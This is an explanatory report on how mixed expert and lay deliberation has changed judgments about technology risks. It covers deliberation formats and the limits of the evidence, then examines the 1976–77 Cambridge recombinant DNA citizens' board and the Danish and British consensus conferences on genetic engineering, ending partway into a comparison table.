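# What mixed expert and lay deliberation has changed in judgments about the risks of new technologies

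## How experts and lay people deliberate together, and what can change

Mixed deliberation is structured discussion in which experts and members of the public exchange information and reasons before anyone records a judgment. Since the 1970s, governments, research agencies and universities have used it to judge the risks of genetic engineering, nuclear power, nanotechnology and other new technologies. More recently, AI developers have begun asking the public about the rules their models should follow. The members of the public are usually called lay participants because they have no professional expertise in the technology under discussion, though they may be highly trained in something else. Among the sixteen lay participants who met in London in 1994 to judge plant biotechnology were a retired engineer and a pilot, as well as a road sweeper and a student still at school, according to the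 Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

When organizers say that a meeting of experts and lay people changed participants' views, they can mean different things. Participants may now think an accident is more likely, care about something they had ignored, have different spending priorities, or accept the technology only on certain terms. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others, and showing that the presence of lay people caused any of them requires further evidence.

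### Why lay people came into technology decisions

The demand grew out of disputes over nuclear power and a wider loss of trust in official experts. In *Public engagement with science*, Weingart, Joubert and Connoway (2021) trace it from the founding of the Union of Concerned Scientists in the United States in 1969, through the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986), to the European controversies over mad cow disease and genetically modified food.

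For much of that time, scientists and officials thought the public objected to new technologies because it lacked facts, a view critics named the deficit model. On this view, risk assessment, the judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, is a job for experts, who then only have to tell the public the answer. Fischhoff (1995) summed up the early stages of this thinking in a list of slogans that starts with "All we have to do is get the numbers right" and moves on to telling people the numbers, then to explaining them.

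The deficit model predicted that people who knew more science would accept more of its products, but Weingart and colleagues report that this prediction failed. *Public engagement*, a study of university faculty, points out that people also judge by their values and attitudes. Yet in surveys scientists still give high priority to informing the public and defending science, so the deficit model persists.

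The rival view is that lay people contribute something experts lack. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) quotes this view's two premises from Powell and Colin, who ran public engagement work: people should have a say in technologies that will affect their lives, and they hold knowledge and perspectives that make decisions more robust. *Deliberation* (National Academies, 1996), a chapter of a report by a US National Research Council committee, gives the example of farm workers, who know best how pesticide is actually applied and therefore how much of it reaches them.

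Values enter even earlier, in the choice of what to count. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mining became much safer when measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per employee. Both figures are correct, but a ministry that needs a fixed tonnage has reason to look at the first, and a miner at the second. *Defining Risk* (Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, 1984) therefore calls the definition of risk a political act that expresses the definers' values. If that is right, experts cannot complete even the "numbers" stage on expertise alone.

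Governments also had motives that had little to do with either view. Academic advocates wanted to democratize science, while ministries and research councils, according to Weingart and colleagues, were trying to cope with threats to their own legitimacy. In France, for example, the government authorized farmers to grow a genetically modified maize in November 1997 and promised a public debate on such crops in the same press release. Environmental groups called this a fait accompli. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, add that the promised debate gave ministers a legitimate way to put off further authorizations while Brussels and Washington pressed for them. A government's decision to convene lay people is therefore weak evidence that it meant to let them change anything.

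### Three formats

In the questioning format, lay participants question experts and then reach conclusions without them. The best-known version is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s. As Marris and Joly describe it, about fifteen citizens prepare over two weekends, draw up questions and pick experts from a management committee's list. On a third weekend they cross-examine the experts before an audience, then withdraw for about a day to write a report for parliament and the press.

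A deliberative poll is larger and does not require participants to agree. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussion and questions to competing experts. They then repeat the original questionnaire. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in answers represent the conclusions the public would reach with better opportunities to become informed and engaged. This is a generous interpretation, since the public at large will never spend such a weekend.

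A consensus report records reasons and conditions but not what each member thought beforehand, while a poll records each person's answers before and after deliberation, but only to questions the organizers wrote. Both depend on framing, which is the choice of what to ask and which answers to allow. Marris and Joly cite critics of the 1994 London conference who wanted to know who had decided what the issues were and what counted as relevant expertise.

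In the parallel format, experts and lay participants judge the same options separately, meet, and may then revise their judgments. The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* describes an early, similar process in Florida. In 1989 the Florida Power Corporation was looking for a place to build a coal-fired power station, and staff and consultants had narrowed the search to 172 areas. Company staff and an advisory group of community leaders then separately chose further criteria for excluding sites and decided how much weight to give each. Each group saw the other's results, and the staff moved its judgments toward those of the advisers. The consultants applied the revised criteria and cut the list to 61, 21, 6 and finally one site with two alternates. The advisers were leaders of business and environmental groups and former officials, so they were lay people only in a loose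 sense. But the case provides a record of professionals changing their minds, which a consensus conference does not.

A joint panel puts experts and lay participants in one group that produces one result. Of the formats, it gives lay people the most direct access to the decision and is the hardest to study, because outsiders cannot tell from a single agreed result who persuaded whom. To find out, an investigator needs each member's private judgment from before the first meeting.

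Organizers can also use different formats at different stages. Ortwin Renn and colleagues proposed a procedure in which interest groups take the lead at the start, technical experts in the middle and randomly selected citizens at the end. The National Academies committee thought the procedure was a useful source of ideas but had not been tried enough to recommend.

### Four kinds of change

Deliberation can change the risk assessment itself, as when someone revises the probability or severity of a harm. It can also change the criteria a group uses to score its options and the numerical weight it gives each criterion. The group may change its priorities, meaning which risks or options it thinks deserve attention or money first. It may also change the conditions attached to a decision, or the policy that follows, by asking for a monitoring scheme, a delay or a ban.

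In an invented example, a town can afford to remove one hazard this year. A flood-prone road kills an average of 0.2 people a year. An old solvent tank has a 1 percent chance each year of a leak that would kill five people, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. The council scores both hazards from 0 to 10 on expected deaths and on unfairness, meaning how far the danger falls on people who gain nothing from it. At first the council gives expected deaths a weight of 0.8 and unfairness a weight of 0.2. After an evening with the tank's neighbors, it changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

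| Hazard | Expected deaths | Unfairness | Total, old weights | Total, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Tank | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

The tank now ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about roads or solvents. It ranks above the road whenever expected deaths carry less than about 54 percent of the weight. An observer who saw only the two rankings might well report, wrongly, that the meeting had made the council more afraid of the tank. The council could also have kept the road first and ordered the tank's owner to install an alarm, which would have changed the conditions placed on the tank without changing its priority.

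Real exercises can also change the criteria for judging risks without changing policy. In the 1990s California ran a project to rank environmental risks as a guide to state priorities. The project set up a committee on environmental justice at the participants' request, and the analysts then paid more attention to how risks fell on different communities. But the governor rejected the project's approach almost at once, according to the National Academies committee.

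### Analysis and deliberation

That committee's report, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, has shaped much of the later thinking about these exercises. An influential 1983 report had treated "risk characterization", the account of a risk that decision makers receive, as a summary of experts' estimates, written at the end of the scientific work and before values were considered. The 1996 committee thought this approach seriously deficient.

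The committee instead proposed an analytic-deliberative process. Analysis here means using rigorous, replicable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation means any process in which people confer, consider evidence and try to persuade each other. The committee wanted each to inform the other at every step, from wording the problem to interpreting the data. Analysts learn from the deliberation which harms and options to study, and participants then reconsider what they wanted in light of the findings.

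The argument for starting so early is that an agency may otherwise do good research on the wrong question. The National Academies' *The Idea of Risk Characterization* says that decisions need "the right science" as well as correct science. The US government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material might leak from a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but many Nevadans were asking why a state without nuclear power plants should take the waste at all, which no leakage estimate could answer. In East Liverpool, Ohio, test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator were supposed to reduce uncertainty but deepened the dispute. Some neighbors worried that by the time the tests were over, too much money would have gone into the plant for the government to refuse it.

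In a negotiation over drinking water, influence ran the other way. Chlorine kills microbes but also forms carcinogenic by-products, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had framed the problem as a trade-off between the two risks. Some members of the negotiating committee, which represented the main interest groups, rejected that framing and argued for another option, keeping the organic matter that reacts with chlorine out of the water. The committee called in 23 specialists, and new data suggested that protecting watersheds would help but would not be enough. The negotiators finally proposed both a prevention rule and a limit on contaminants, an outcome that, the National Academies committee notes, nobody had anticipated.

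The report gives three separate grounds for deliberation: it is more democratic, it improves the substance of decisions, and it makes them easier to accept. Only the claim about substance requires judgments to change, so an exercise could leave every estimate, weight and ranking the same and still succeed on the other two grounds. The report also acknowledges that deliberation can harden positions or serve parties that benefit from delay, and that there was "little systematic knowledge about what works", partly because agencies rarely reported the results of their own efforts.

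### The missing comparison group

Most exercises have no comparison group of similar people who answered the same questions at the same times without taking part. A change between the first and last questionnaires may therefore come from the discussion, the reading, something in the news that month, or talk at home. If the participants volunteered, their reaction may also differ from the public's.

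Cobb acknowledges these limits in the American citizen panels he studied in 2008. Participants were not randomly assigned, and they could talk to anyone they liked between sessions. Of those selected, 44 percent were Democrats and 9 percent were Republicans, because very few Republicans applied. Twelve people who started did not complete the final questionnaire. The measured changes could still be real, but their cause is uncertain.

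Randomized experiments with a comparison group can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of information. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed about 2,000 adults across Tanzania on what to do with newly discovered natural gas. They showed 702 of them a half-hour video on the options and invited 401 of those, chosen at random, to a two-day deliberative poll, which 370 attended. The video alone raised knowledge but had no detectable effect on policy opinions. The invitation to deliberate raised support for selling gas abroad and lowered support for handing out the revenue as cash, each by roughly 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). The researchers also assigned participants to small groups at random, which let them test for group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further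 in the direction its majority already favored, and they found none.

A deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002 used its own participants as a control. Groups discussed the local airport and the sharing of property tax revenue in random order, and everyone answered a questionnaire between the two discussions. By then, participants who had discussed revenue sharing had sharply changed their views on it. Those who had yet to discuss it had not changed theirs, although they had received the same invitation and briefing papers. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because people had already debated it. The main local paper had run 74 articles on the airport in a year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

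By contrast, Goodin and Niemeyer found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that jurors in an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue changed their attitudes more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. This conflicts with the Tanzanian result less than it seems to, because the jurors' information phase involved a good deal of private reflection, whereas "information" in Tanzania was a short video. The Tanzanian and New Haven sessions also combined small-group talk with questions to experts, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the talking. Together they support the modest conclusion that attending such an event can move opinion further than briefing material does, especially on questions people have not yet thought about.

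These studies do not settle whether including lay people matters, because the researchers drew the deliberators from the general public and did not compare expert panels with and without lay members. A test would randomly assign comparable panels to work with or without lay members, and give them the same question, documents, experts and time. Every member, including the experts, would privately record estimates, weights, rankings and conditions before and after deliberating. The test would need many panels, because people who have talked to each other are not independent cases. Another set of expert panels should receive a written summary of public opinion but have no lay members. If their judgments changed just as much, a good survey would be enough. In the parallel format, the equivalent control is a group of experts who simply score the options a second time.

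Comparisons across finished exercises cannot replace a randomized test. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) covers 22 citizen panels and links better reasoning to early group-building and longer duration, but panels that differ in length usually differ in many other ways. Randomly assigning group membership is feasible. In a Finnish experiment, *The development of democratic attitudes and civic virtues*, the organizers randomly placed citizens in groups with or without politicians, and the citizens-only groups showed no greater gain in civic virtues. This result concerns politicians and civic virtues rather than technical experts and judgments of risk. Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) came closer in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, a Canadian trial that randomized whether patients were involved.

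## The Cambridge citizens' board on recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1977

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a board of residents whether a new kind of genetic experiment endangered the public. The board essentially used a questioning format, some years before Danish organizers developed the consensus conference. Its members listened for months to scientists who disagreed with each other, then wrote their recommendations on their own. The city council made nearly all of the recommendations law.

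### The experiments and the scientists' own rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different sources with enzymes and joining the pieces. They then put the result into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. In the 1970s the bacterium was usually a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a species that lives in the human gut, and people worried that an altered strain might escape and settle there. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. After a younger biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, Berg postponed putting the hybrid DNA into E. coli. This account of Berg's decision comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, during the dispute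 that followed.

Laboratories can guard against an escape with physical barriers, graded from P1 to P4. P1 is little more than an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, and P2 is somewhat stricter. A P3 laboratory controls who enters and keeps its air pressure low, so that air leaks in rather than out. P4 adds air locks, showers, a change of clothes and treatment of waste and air, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a statement by an activist group critical of the research. Laboratories can also use a host organism that survives poorly elsewhere. The NIH graded this biological containment separately, and EK2 meant a weakened E. coli that rarely survives outside the laboratory.

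In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments it found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The pause ended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, where about 150 molecular biologists agreed that work should resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and that some experiments should still wait. Four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

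The Asilomar conference did not settle how large the danger was. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped organize it, acknowledged in 1977 that scientists still did not know whether most recombinant DNA experiments could produce a hazardous organism. In a talk reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), she wrote that the NIH rules therefore rested on "judgment and consensus". The public had not taken part either. Science for the People had sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but Fredrickson reports no formal discussion of it.

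The National Institutes of Health issued its full *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* on June 23, 1976. They set containment requirements for most feasible experiments but governed only research that the agency supported, so they did not cover private industry.

### A moratorium and a board

The Cambridge council held its first hearing on the same day. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, some of its own biologists objected, and a local weekly had put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime enemy of the university, ran the meeting. In *Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's recording of the hearing, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning its jargon, because most people in the room were laypeople.

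On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a review board and a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments in the city. Science for the People complained that lower-level experiments continued with almost no physical barriers, although nobody had measured whether they were any safer. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days. This delayed the universities only briefly. MIT's laboratories were ready only in late December and Harvard's were due in June 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, so the moratorium held up finished laboratories at MIT for about six weeks before it ended in early February.

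The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. Some people had urged him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected this because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, since the scientists were themselves divided and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He appointed nine residents:

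- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chairman
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped direct a program in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
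- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a physician specializing in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker

Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*), and Hayes became chairman. That left eight voting members, four women and four men. Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members, but the city manager's letter and the reports from the time support nine appointed members, eight of them voting.

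None of the eight members did research on recombinant DNA, but some were more clearly lay people than others. One was an infectious disease specialist, who knew a good deal about what bacteria do to people, and two had sat on the city council. Sullivan picked people who were active in Cambridge life, so the board was not a random sample of residents.

The board had to consider whether P3 research in Cambridge might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". Sullivan asked it to review the NIH guidelines, both kinds of containment, the monitoring of compliance and the procedures for accidents such as fires. It could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans. Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* that the board was supposed to finish in two months. It took more than four. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing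 ‘God’s Law’*, the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses included NIH officials, eminent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Cambridge Day (2026), a local news outlet, compares the board to a jury hearing arguments from both sides.

### The verdict, item by item

The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. According to Dalton's Harvard Crimson article *DNA, Eventually* (January 1977), Hayes said when he presented the report that month that the board had taken these safeguards from the reports of other groups studying the research. He named the source of only one. The table lists the main rules in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) and what is known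 of their origin.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Each institution writes a manual of procedures and trains all laboratory staff in safety | Borrowed, source not named |
| Each institution's biohazards committee includes a technicians' representative and at least one community member from outside the institution | Borrowed, source not named |
| All P3 experiments use EK2 biological containment or better | Borrowed from a University of Michigan study |
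| Laboratories check that the host strain is pure and test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics | Borrowed, source not named |
| Institutions try to monitor whether the organism survives in workers' bodies, including the gut | Borrowed, source not named |
| Institutions investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city | Borrowed, or added by the health commissioner |
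| A city biohazards committee reviews every project and inspects laboratories | Board proposal, no outside source reported |
| No experiments that need more than P3 with EK2 | Board proposal, no outside source reported |

There is doubt about the illness rule because the ordinance lists six safeguards but draws on five articles of the board's report and on a separate report by the health commissioner. The council added fines of $200 a day and let the commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules.

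The National Library of Medicine highlights two ways Cambridge went beyond the NIH, by including technicians in oversight and by making training compulsory. Previously, scientists could oversee the work without including anyone who handled the cultures every day. Technicians would probably be among the first people exposed to an escaped organism, and the board had heard some of them testify.

Dalton thought the EK2 rule was probably the most important addition. Hayes said the Michigan study had recommended it at every level from P1 to P4, but the university's regents had limited it to P3 and P4 to save money. He defended it as insurance. Some board members expected the NIH to move experiments from P4 laboratories down to P3, and using a weaker bacterium would "put one more caution on the experiment" with little trouble for the researcher. The ordinance also guarded against this by requiring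 the city committee's approval if the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment.

On February 7, 1977, the council passed the ordinance 9–0. Vellucci had tried to ban the research outright and lost. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who steered the proposals through, thought a ban would be pointless because scientists would continue the research in their basements in the next town.

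### How scientists and critics received it

George Wald, a Harvard biologist, continued to oppose the research but said the board had done a highly successful job of educating itself and had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and was one of the research's leading supporters, was also impressed, but he thought the board's rules for P3 experiments were stricter than the danger required, since they would be safe enough for P4. He also doubted that any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites required EK2 at P3, which seems to conflict with what Hayes said about Michigan. Singer wrote that the report should quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle complex technical issues.

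Praise from both sides is good evidence that the board understood what it heard, but weaker evidence that it reached the right answer, since Wald and Meselson still disagreed about the answer.

Park and Thacher, writing for Science for the People, were pleased that non-experts had judged experts but thought the board's assignment too narrow. It covered immediate health and safety but not who would profit from genetic engineering, what people would use it for or how it might affect ecosystems over time. They did not much blame the members, because they doubted that any representative committee would have taken a position far from the center unless an organized public movement backed it. The board itself wrote that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond its charge. Park and Thacher's objection to the framing is fair, because a board asked whether a laboratory is safe will probably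 answer with safety rules. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, has since criticized the debate for dealing almost entirely with accidents and ignoring deliberate misuse.

### What the board changed

The board sided on the main question with the scientists who wanted to proceed, but the conditions on the research and its oversight changed. How much stricter the new conditions were than the NIH's is a matter of judgment. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* called them only slightly stricter, while Park and Thacher called them significantly stricter. The main difference in containment was the EK2 requirement. Oversight changed more, because researchers now answered to a city committee that could visit their laboratories.

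It is harder to say whether anyone's risk assessment changed, because nobody seems to have recorded what the members believed before the first witness spoke. The board allowed the work but did not necessarily accept the reassurances that came with it. Krimsky, in comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, wrote that many claims of safety rested on analogy and thin data, and that some members doubted whether tests under ideal conditions would hold up in a working laboratory. On this account, the board treated the experts' estimate as unreliable and asked for protection in case it was wrong, without substituting an estimate of its own.

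The board may also have added a consideration. According to Krimsky, the NIH guidelines concentrated on the short-term spread of organisms, but the board also worried about agents that might cause disease only after many years. It asked the federal government for a national registry of people working with recombinant DNA so that researchers could track their long-term health. It also wanted the NIH rules extended to industry. Krimsky was a member of the board and proud of the result, so his account of what persuaded the board deserves some caution.

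A panel of scientists would quite possibly have written the same conditions, since most of the safeguards were already in other groups' reports and, by Hayes's account, the Michigan regents had settled on the same EK2 rule for P3. Cambridge had no expert panel for comparison. But scientists might have had trouble getting their conditions through the council. Councillors who had split 5–4 over a temporary pause voted 9–0 for permanent rules after a board with no stake in the research had endorsed them. The comparison is rough because the votes were on different questions, but the board's most distinctive contribution seems to have been its authority with the politicians.

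### The ordinance and the feared hazards

The fears faded quickly. In 1977, a scientific meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of the laboratory strain of E. coli turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. Hayes had been right to expect this, but the reason was new evidence that the danger was smaller than had been thought. The city committee was still thorough when it inspected Harvard's new laboratory in October 1978. Its chairman, Donald Dressler, said it had to consider "even improbable accidents such as senseless acts of vandalism", The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported.

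Half a century later, Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. The Cambridge rules explain little of this record, because laboratories without them have had the same one. The record also does not show that the board was foolish to ask for the rules, since people knew so little in 1976 and Hayes expected the main precaution to be cheap.

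The ordinance remained in force after the fears had faded. In 1981 the council voted 8–1 to extend it to private companies, with Vellucci the only vote against, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The city committee still exists and is called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022). Now 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee, believes that settled local rules helped attract firms such as Biogen, which opened there in 1983. He is not a neutral judge, and having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

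## Consensus conferences on genetic engineering in Denmark and Britain

Denmark made regular use of the questioning format that the Cambridge board had used once, in response to a local dispute. In the mid-1980s its parliament created the Danish Board of Technology, a small public body, to stimulate debate about new technologies and advise members of parliament. *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (Gakhal and Chen, 2020) reports more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the government closed the board and a private foundation took over its work. The first conference was on genetic engineering, and the board returned to the subject several times. Britain borrowed the procedure in 1994, also for genetic engineering.

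### The procedure from invitation to report

The consensus conference came from American medicine, where panels of experts began meeting in 1977 to agree on assessments of medical technologies. The Danes kept the name but put lay people at the center instead of experts, according to Hendriks (2005) in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*.

The governors of the Danish Board of Technology pick six or seven projects a year from well over 100 suggestions, and only one or two of the projects are consensus conferences (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). For a conference topic, organizers look for a question on which the legislature may act within about six months (Atlee, *How consensus conferences are organized*).

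The organizers then invite randomly selected citizens. From those who want to take part, they choose about 14 who vary as much as possible in age, gender, education, occupation and home region, and they try to screen out people with hidden expertise. Meanwhile, a planning committee of six to eight professionals lists possible experts and approves the introductory reading, which a science journalist often writes. According to *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007), the committee's main task is to keep the project balanced between disciplines.

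Over the two preparatory weekends, the panel writes its questions and helps choose the experts, usually 12 to 15, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute. A facilitator, who should not be an expert either, helps the members work together.

The conference itself lasts four days. The first two are for public questioning, with breaks for the panel to prepare more questions or clear up points it has not understood. The panel has the last two to write its report and read it out in public. At some conferences, the experts may then reply and the panel may revise its text. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the model, the panel is supposed to reach agreement through discussion, not a majority vote. The whole process takes eight days spread over about three months. Hendriks puts the cost of a conference at $70,000 to $200,000.

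People outside Denmark often believe that parliament must consider the report it receives, but Hendriks points out that parliament has no such duty.

Lars Klüver, who worked at the board for many years, presumed that a panel's knowledge and opinions would change along the way but its basic values would not, according to the Open University's *The consensus conference concept*. If he was right, a panel should revise its risk assessments and the conditions it sets, but weigh different considerations roughly as it did before. Nobody has tested this properly, and opinions and values are hard to tell apart.

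### What the Danish panels recommended

The 1987 panel on gene technology in industry and agriculture considered ethics as well as risk. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, reports that parliament followed one of the panel's main recommendations by excluding animals from the national gene technology research program for 1987 to 1990. The rest of the program went ahead. According to Siune and Mejlgaard (2001), in *Public Understanding of Science*, the program was Denmark's first in gene technology and had a budget of 475 million kroner (about 64 million euros).

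Two years later a panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes and insects in food. The panel advised the government not to fund the technology. Parliament then decided against irradiating any food except dry spices.

The Danish conferences on irradiation and genetic modification are the usual evidence that Danish panels make policy. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* describes their effects as "unequivocal" and says parliament endorsed advice not to fund either technology. For genetic modification, this can't be right as it stands, because Denmark funded a large research program that left out animals, then a second one, worth 456 million kroner, from 1991 to 1995. The panel can claim credit only for the exclusion of animals from the first program.

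In November 1992 a panel on genetically altered, or "technological", animals agreed unanimously on its statement. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, thought that lay people did the job as well as an ethicist could and had "large political credibility", which no single academic can get. But he was an organizer praising his own method, and credibility with politicians does not guarantee their votes.

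The 1995 conference was about gene therapy, which treats disease by putting DNA into a patient's cells. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) sets out a broad agenda: whether the methods were safe, whether future generations could inherit the changes, what treatment would cost, how repeated "repairs" to the body might alter people's view of themselves, and whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. Experts, relying on Danish patent practice, also told the panel that nobody could patent a medical treatment. In October, a few weeks after the conference, the board presented the panel's report as a contribution to parliament's upcoming decisions, but it was too early to tell whether the report would influence them.

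### How much credit the panels deserve

The 1987 exclusion is the strongest evidence that a consensus conference directly influenced genetic engineering policy. The board timed the conference to coincide with the parliamentary debate, the panel made a specific recommendation, and parliament adopted it.

But parliament was already wary of genetic engineering before any panel met. In 1986 a "green" majority passed the Gene Technology Act, which banned the release of genetically modified organisms except in special circumstances. By then, two companies had announced plans to use such organisms to make insulin and human growth hormone, and the environmental group NOAH had been campaigning for legislation. Parliament also paid NOAH and some trade unions to stimulate further debate, and NOAH ran ten public conferences, whose themes included animal welfare and ethics. Parliament might therefore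 have left animals out of the research program even without a panel.

The way organizers choose topics makes the problem worse. If they pick questions that the legislature is about to take up, legislation will often follow a conference even when nobody in parliament has read the report. Hendriks adds that parties, expert committees and interest groups also give advice, and when several of them recommend the same thing, there is no good way to tell whose advice counted. The case for a panel's influence would be more convincing if only the panel had made the recommendation. Another Danish success was a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants. A panel had taken a strong position against such tests, and Heierbacher rightly credits the ban only "partly" to the conference.

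In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Simon Joss (1998) combined a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament with in-depth interviews and a representative opinion poll on whether the public was aware of the conferences. Heierbacher gives figures from a European study that is almost certainly this one. In that study, 75 percent of members of parliament were familiar with consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 percent of those familiar with the format thought that conferences sometimes led to parliamentary discussions or to initiatives such as laws and guidelines.

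That is about one member in ten overall, and "sometimes" is an easy standard to meet. The figure is hard to reconcile with the claim of unequivocal effects. It may understate the influence somewhat, since a few specialists on the relevant committee can matter more than everyone else, and politicians may not remember where they got an idea. But the board's own experience also suggests limited influence. Its reports often arrived years before parliament considered an issue or a few months after it had decided, and the staff had to keep reminding members that the board existed.

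Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology without replacing their judgment, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. Denmark after 1987 fits this description. By 1990 the board and an adult education association had supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, often with speakers from environmental groups. In the following years, Danish regulators had to answer publicly for the effects of modified crops on herbicide use and on farming in general, while the dominant EU governments largely took the benefits for granted. Members of parliament pressed the regulators with questions from campaigners, and Denmark then asked the EU to assess the same effects.

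Levidow counts this as an indirect influence of the 1987 conference. If he is right, it was more important than the exclusion of animals, because it changed the criteria that regulators had to use. But the campaigners were already active before the conference and applied much of the pressure afterwards, so the panel probably played only a small part.

### Britain, 1994

The Science Museum in London organized Britain's first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, with funding from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public body. The council, which considered crops the least contentious part of biotechnology, hesitated until the museum proposed them as the topic. Civil servants objected that policymakers were not discussing crops.

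More than 400 people answered advertisements in regional newspapers, and a steering committee chose 16 of them for the panel. This method is weaker than random invitation because it draws only on people already interested enough to apply. After two weekends of preparation, the panel had seven questions, including what plant biotechnology would mean for consumers, what moral problems it raised and whether anyone could regulate it effectively. Over three days in November, the panel put the questions to experts from the research council, the regulators, the seed company Zeneca and Greenpeace, then wrote its eight-page report without outside help, according to Times Higher Education.

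The panel accepted the technology on conditions. It thought that biotechnology "could change the world" but that economic and social structures would have to adapt for people to get the benefits and limit the risks. It considered British regulation among the strictest but thought it still needed improvement. The panel also opposed any extension of patent rights, contrary to government policy, and wanted compulsory labels on genetically modified food.

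People read this report in opposite ways. The organizers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group, the Genetics Forum, published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with the government. The report contained support for both readings, since it listed benefits, risks and some disadvantages that the panel thought predictable. Conditional acceptance leaves open how much weight the conditions carry, so a reader looking for approval can ignore them.

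The effect on policy was negligible, according to the Open University's summary. Parliament had no relevant decision to make, and there was little public debate to which the report could contribute. The head of the research council promised to take the findings into account in funding discussions. Industry and other ministries were pressing for looser rules on biotechnology, and officials at the environment ministry thought that a lay panel asking for better regulation would help them resist. If the panel had any effect, it was to help defend existing conditions.

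### The same procedure in other countries

By 2005 organizers in 16 countries had held at least 50 consensus conferences, including an American adaptation that researchers later used for nanotechnology. Hendriks finds little evidence of substantive effects on policy outside Denmark. She also reports that politicians, officials and other influential people often changed their view of lay citizens but rarely their view of the issue.

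Three panels considered genetically modified crops or food within five years.

| Panel | View of the technology | Ownership and public control | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | Acceptable if regulation improves and society adapts | No extension of patents; compulsory labels | No decision pending; some officials used the report to defend existing rules |
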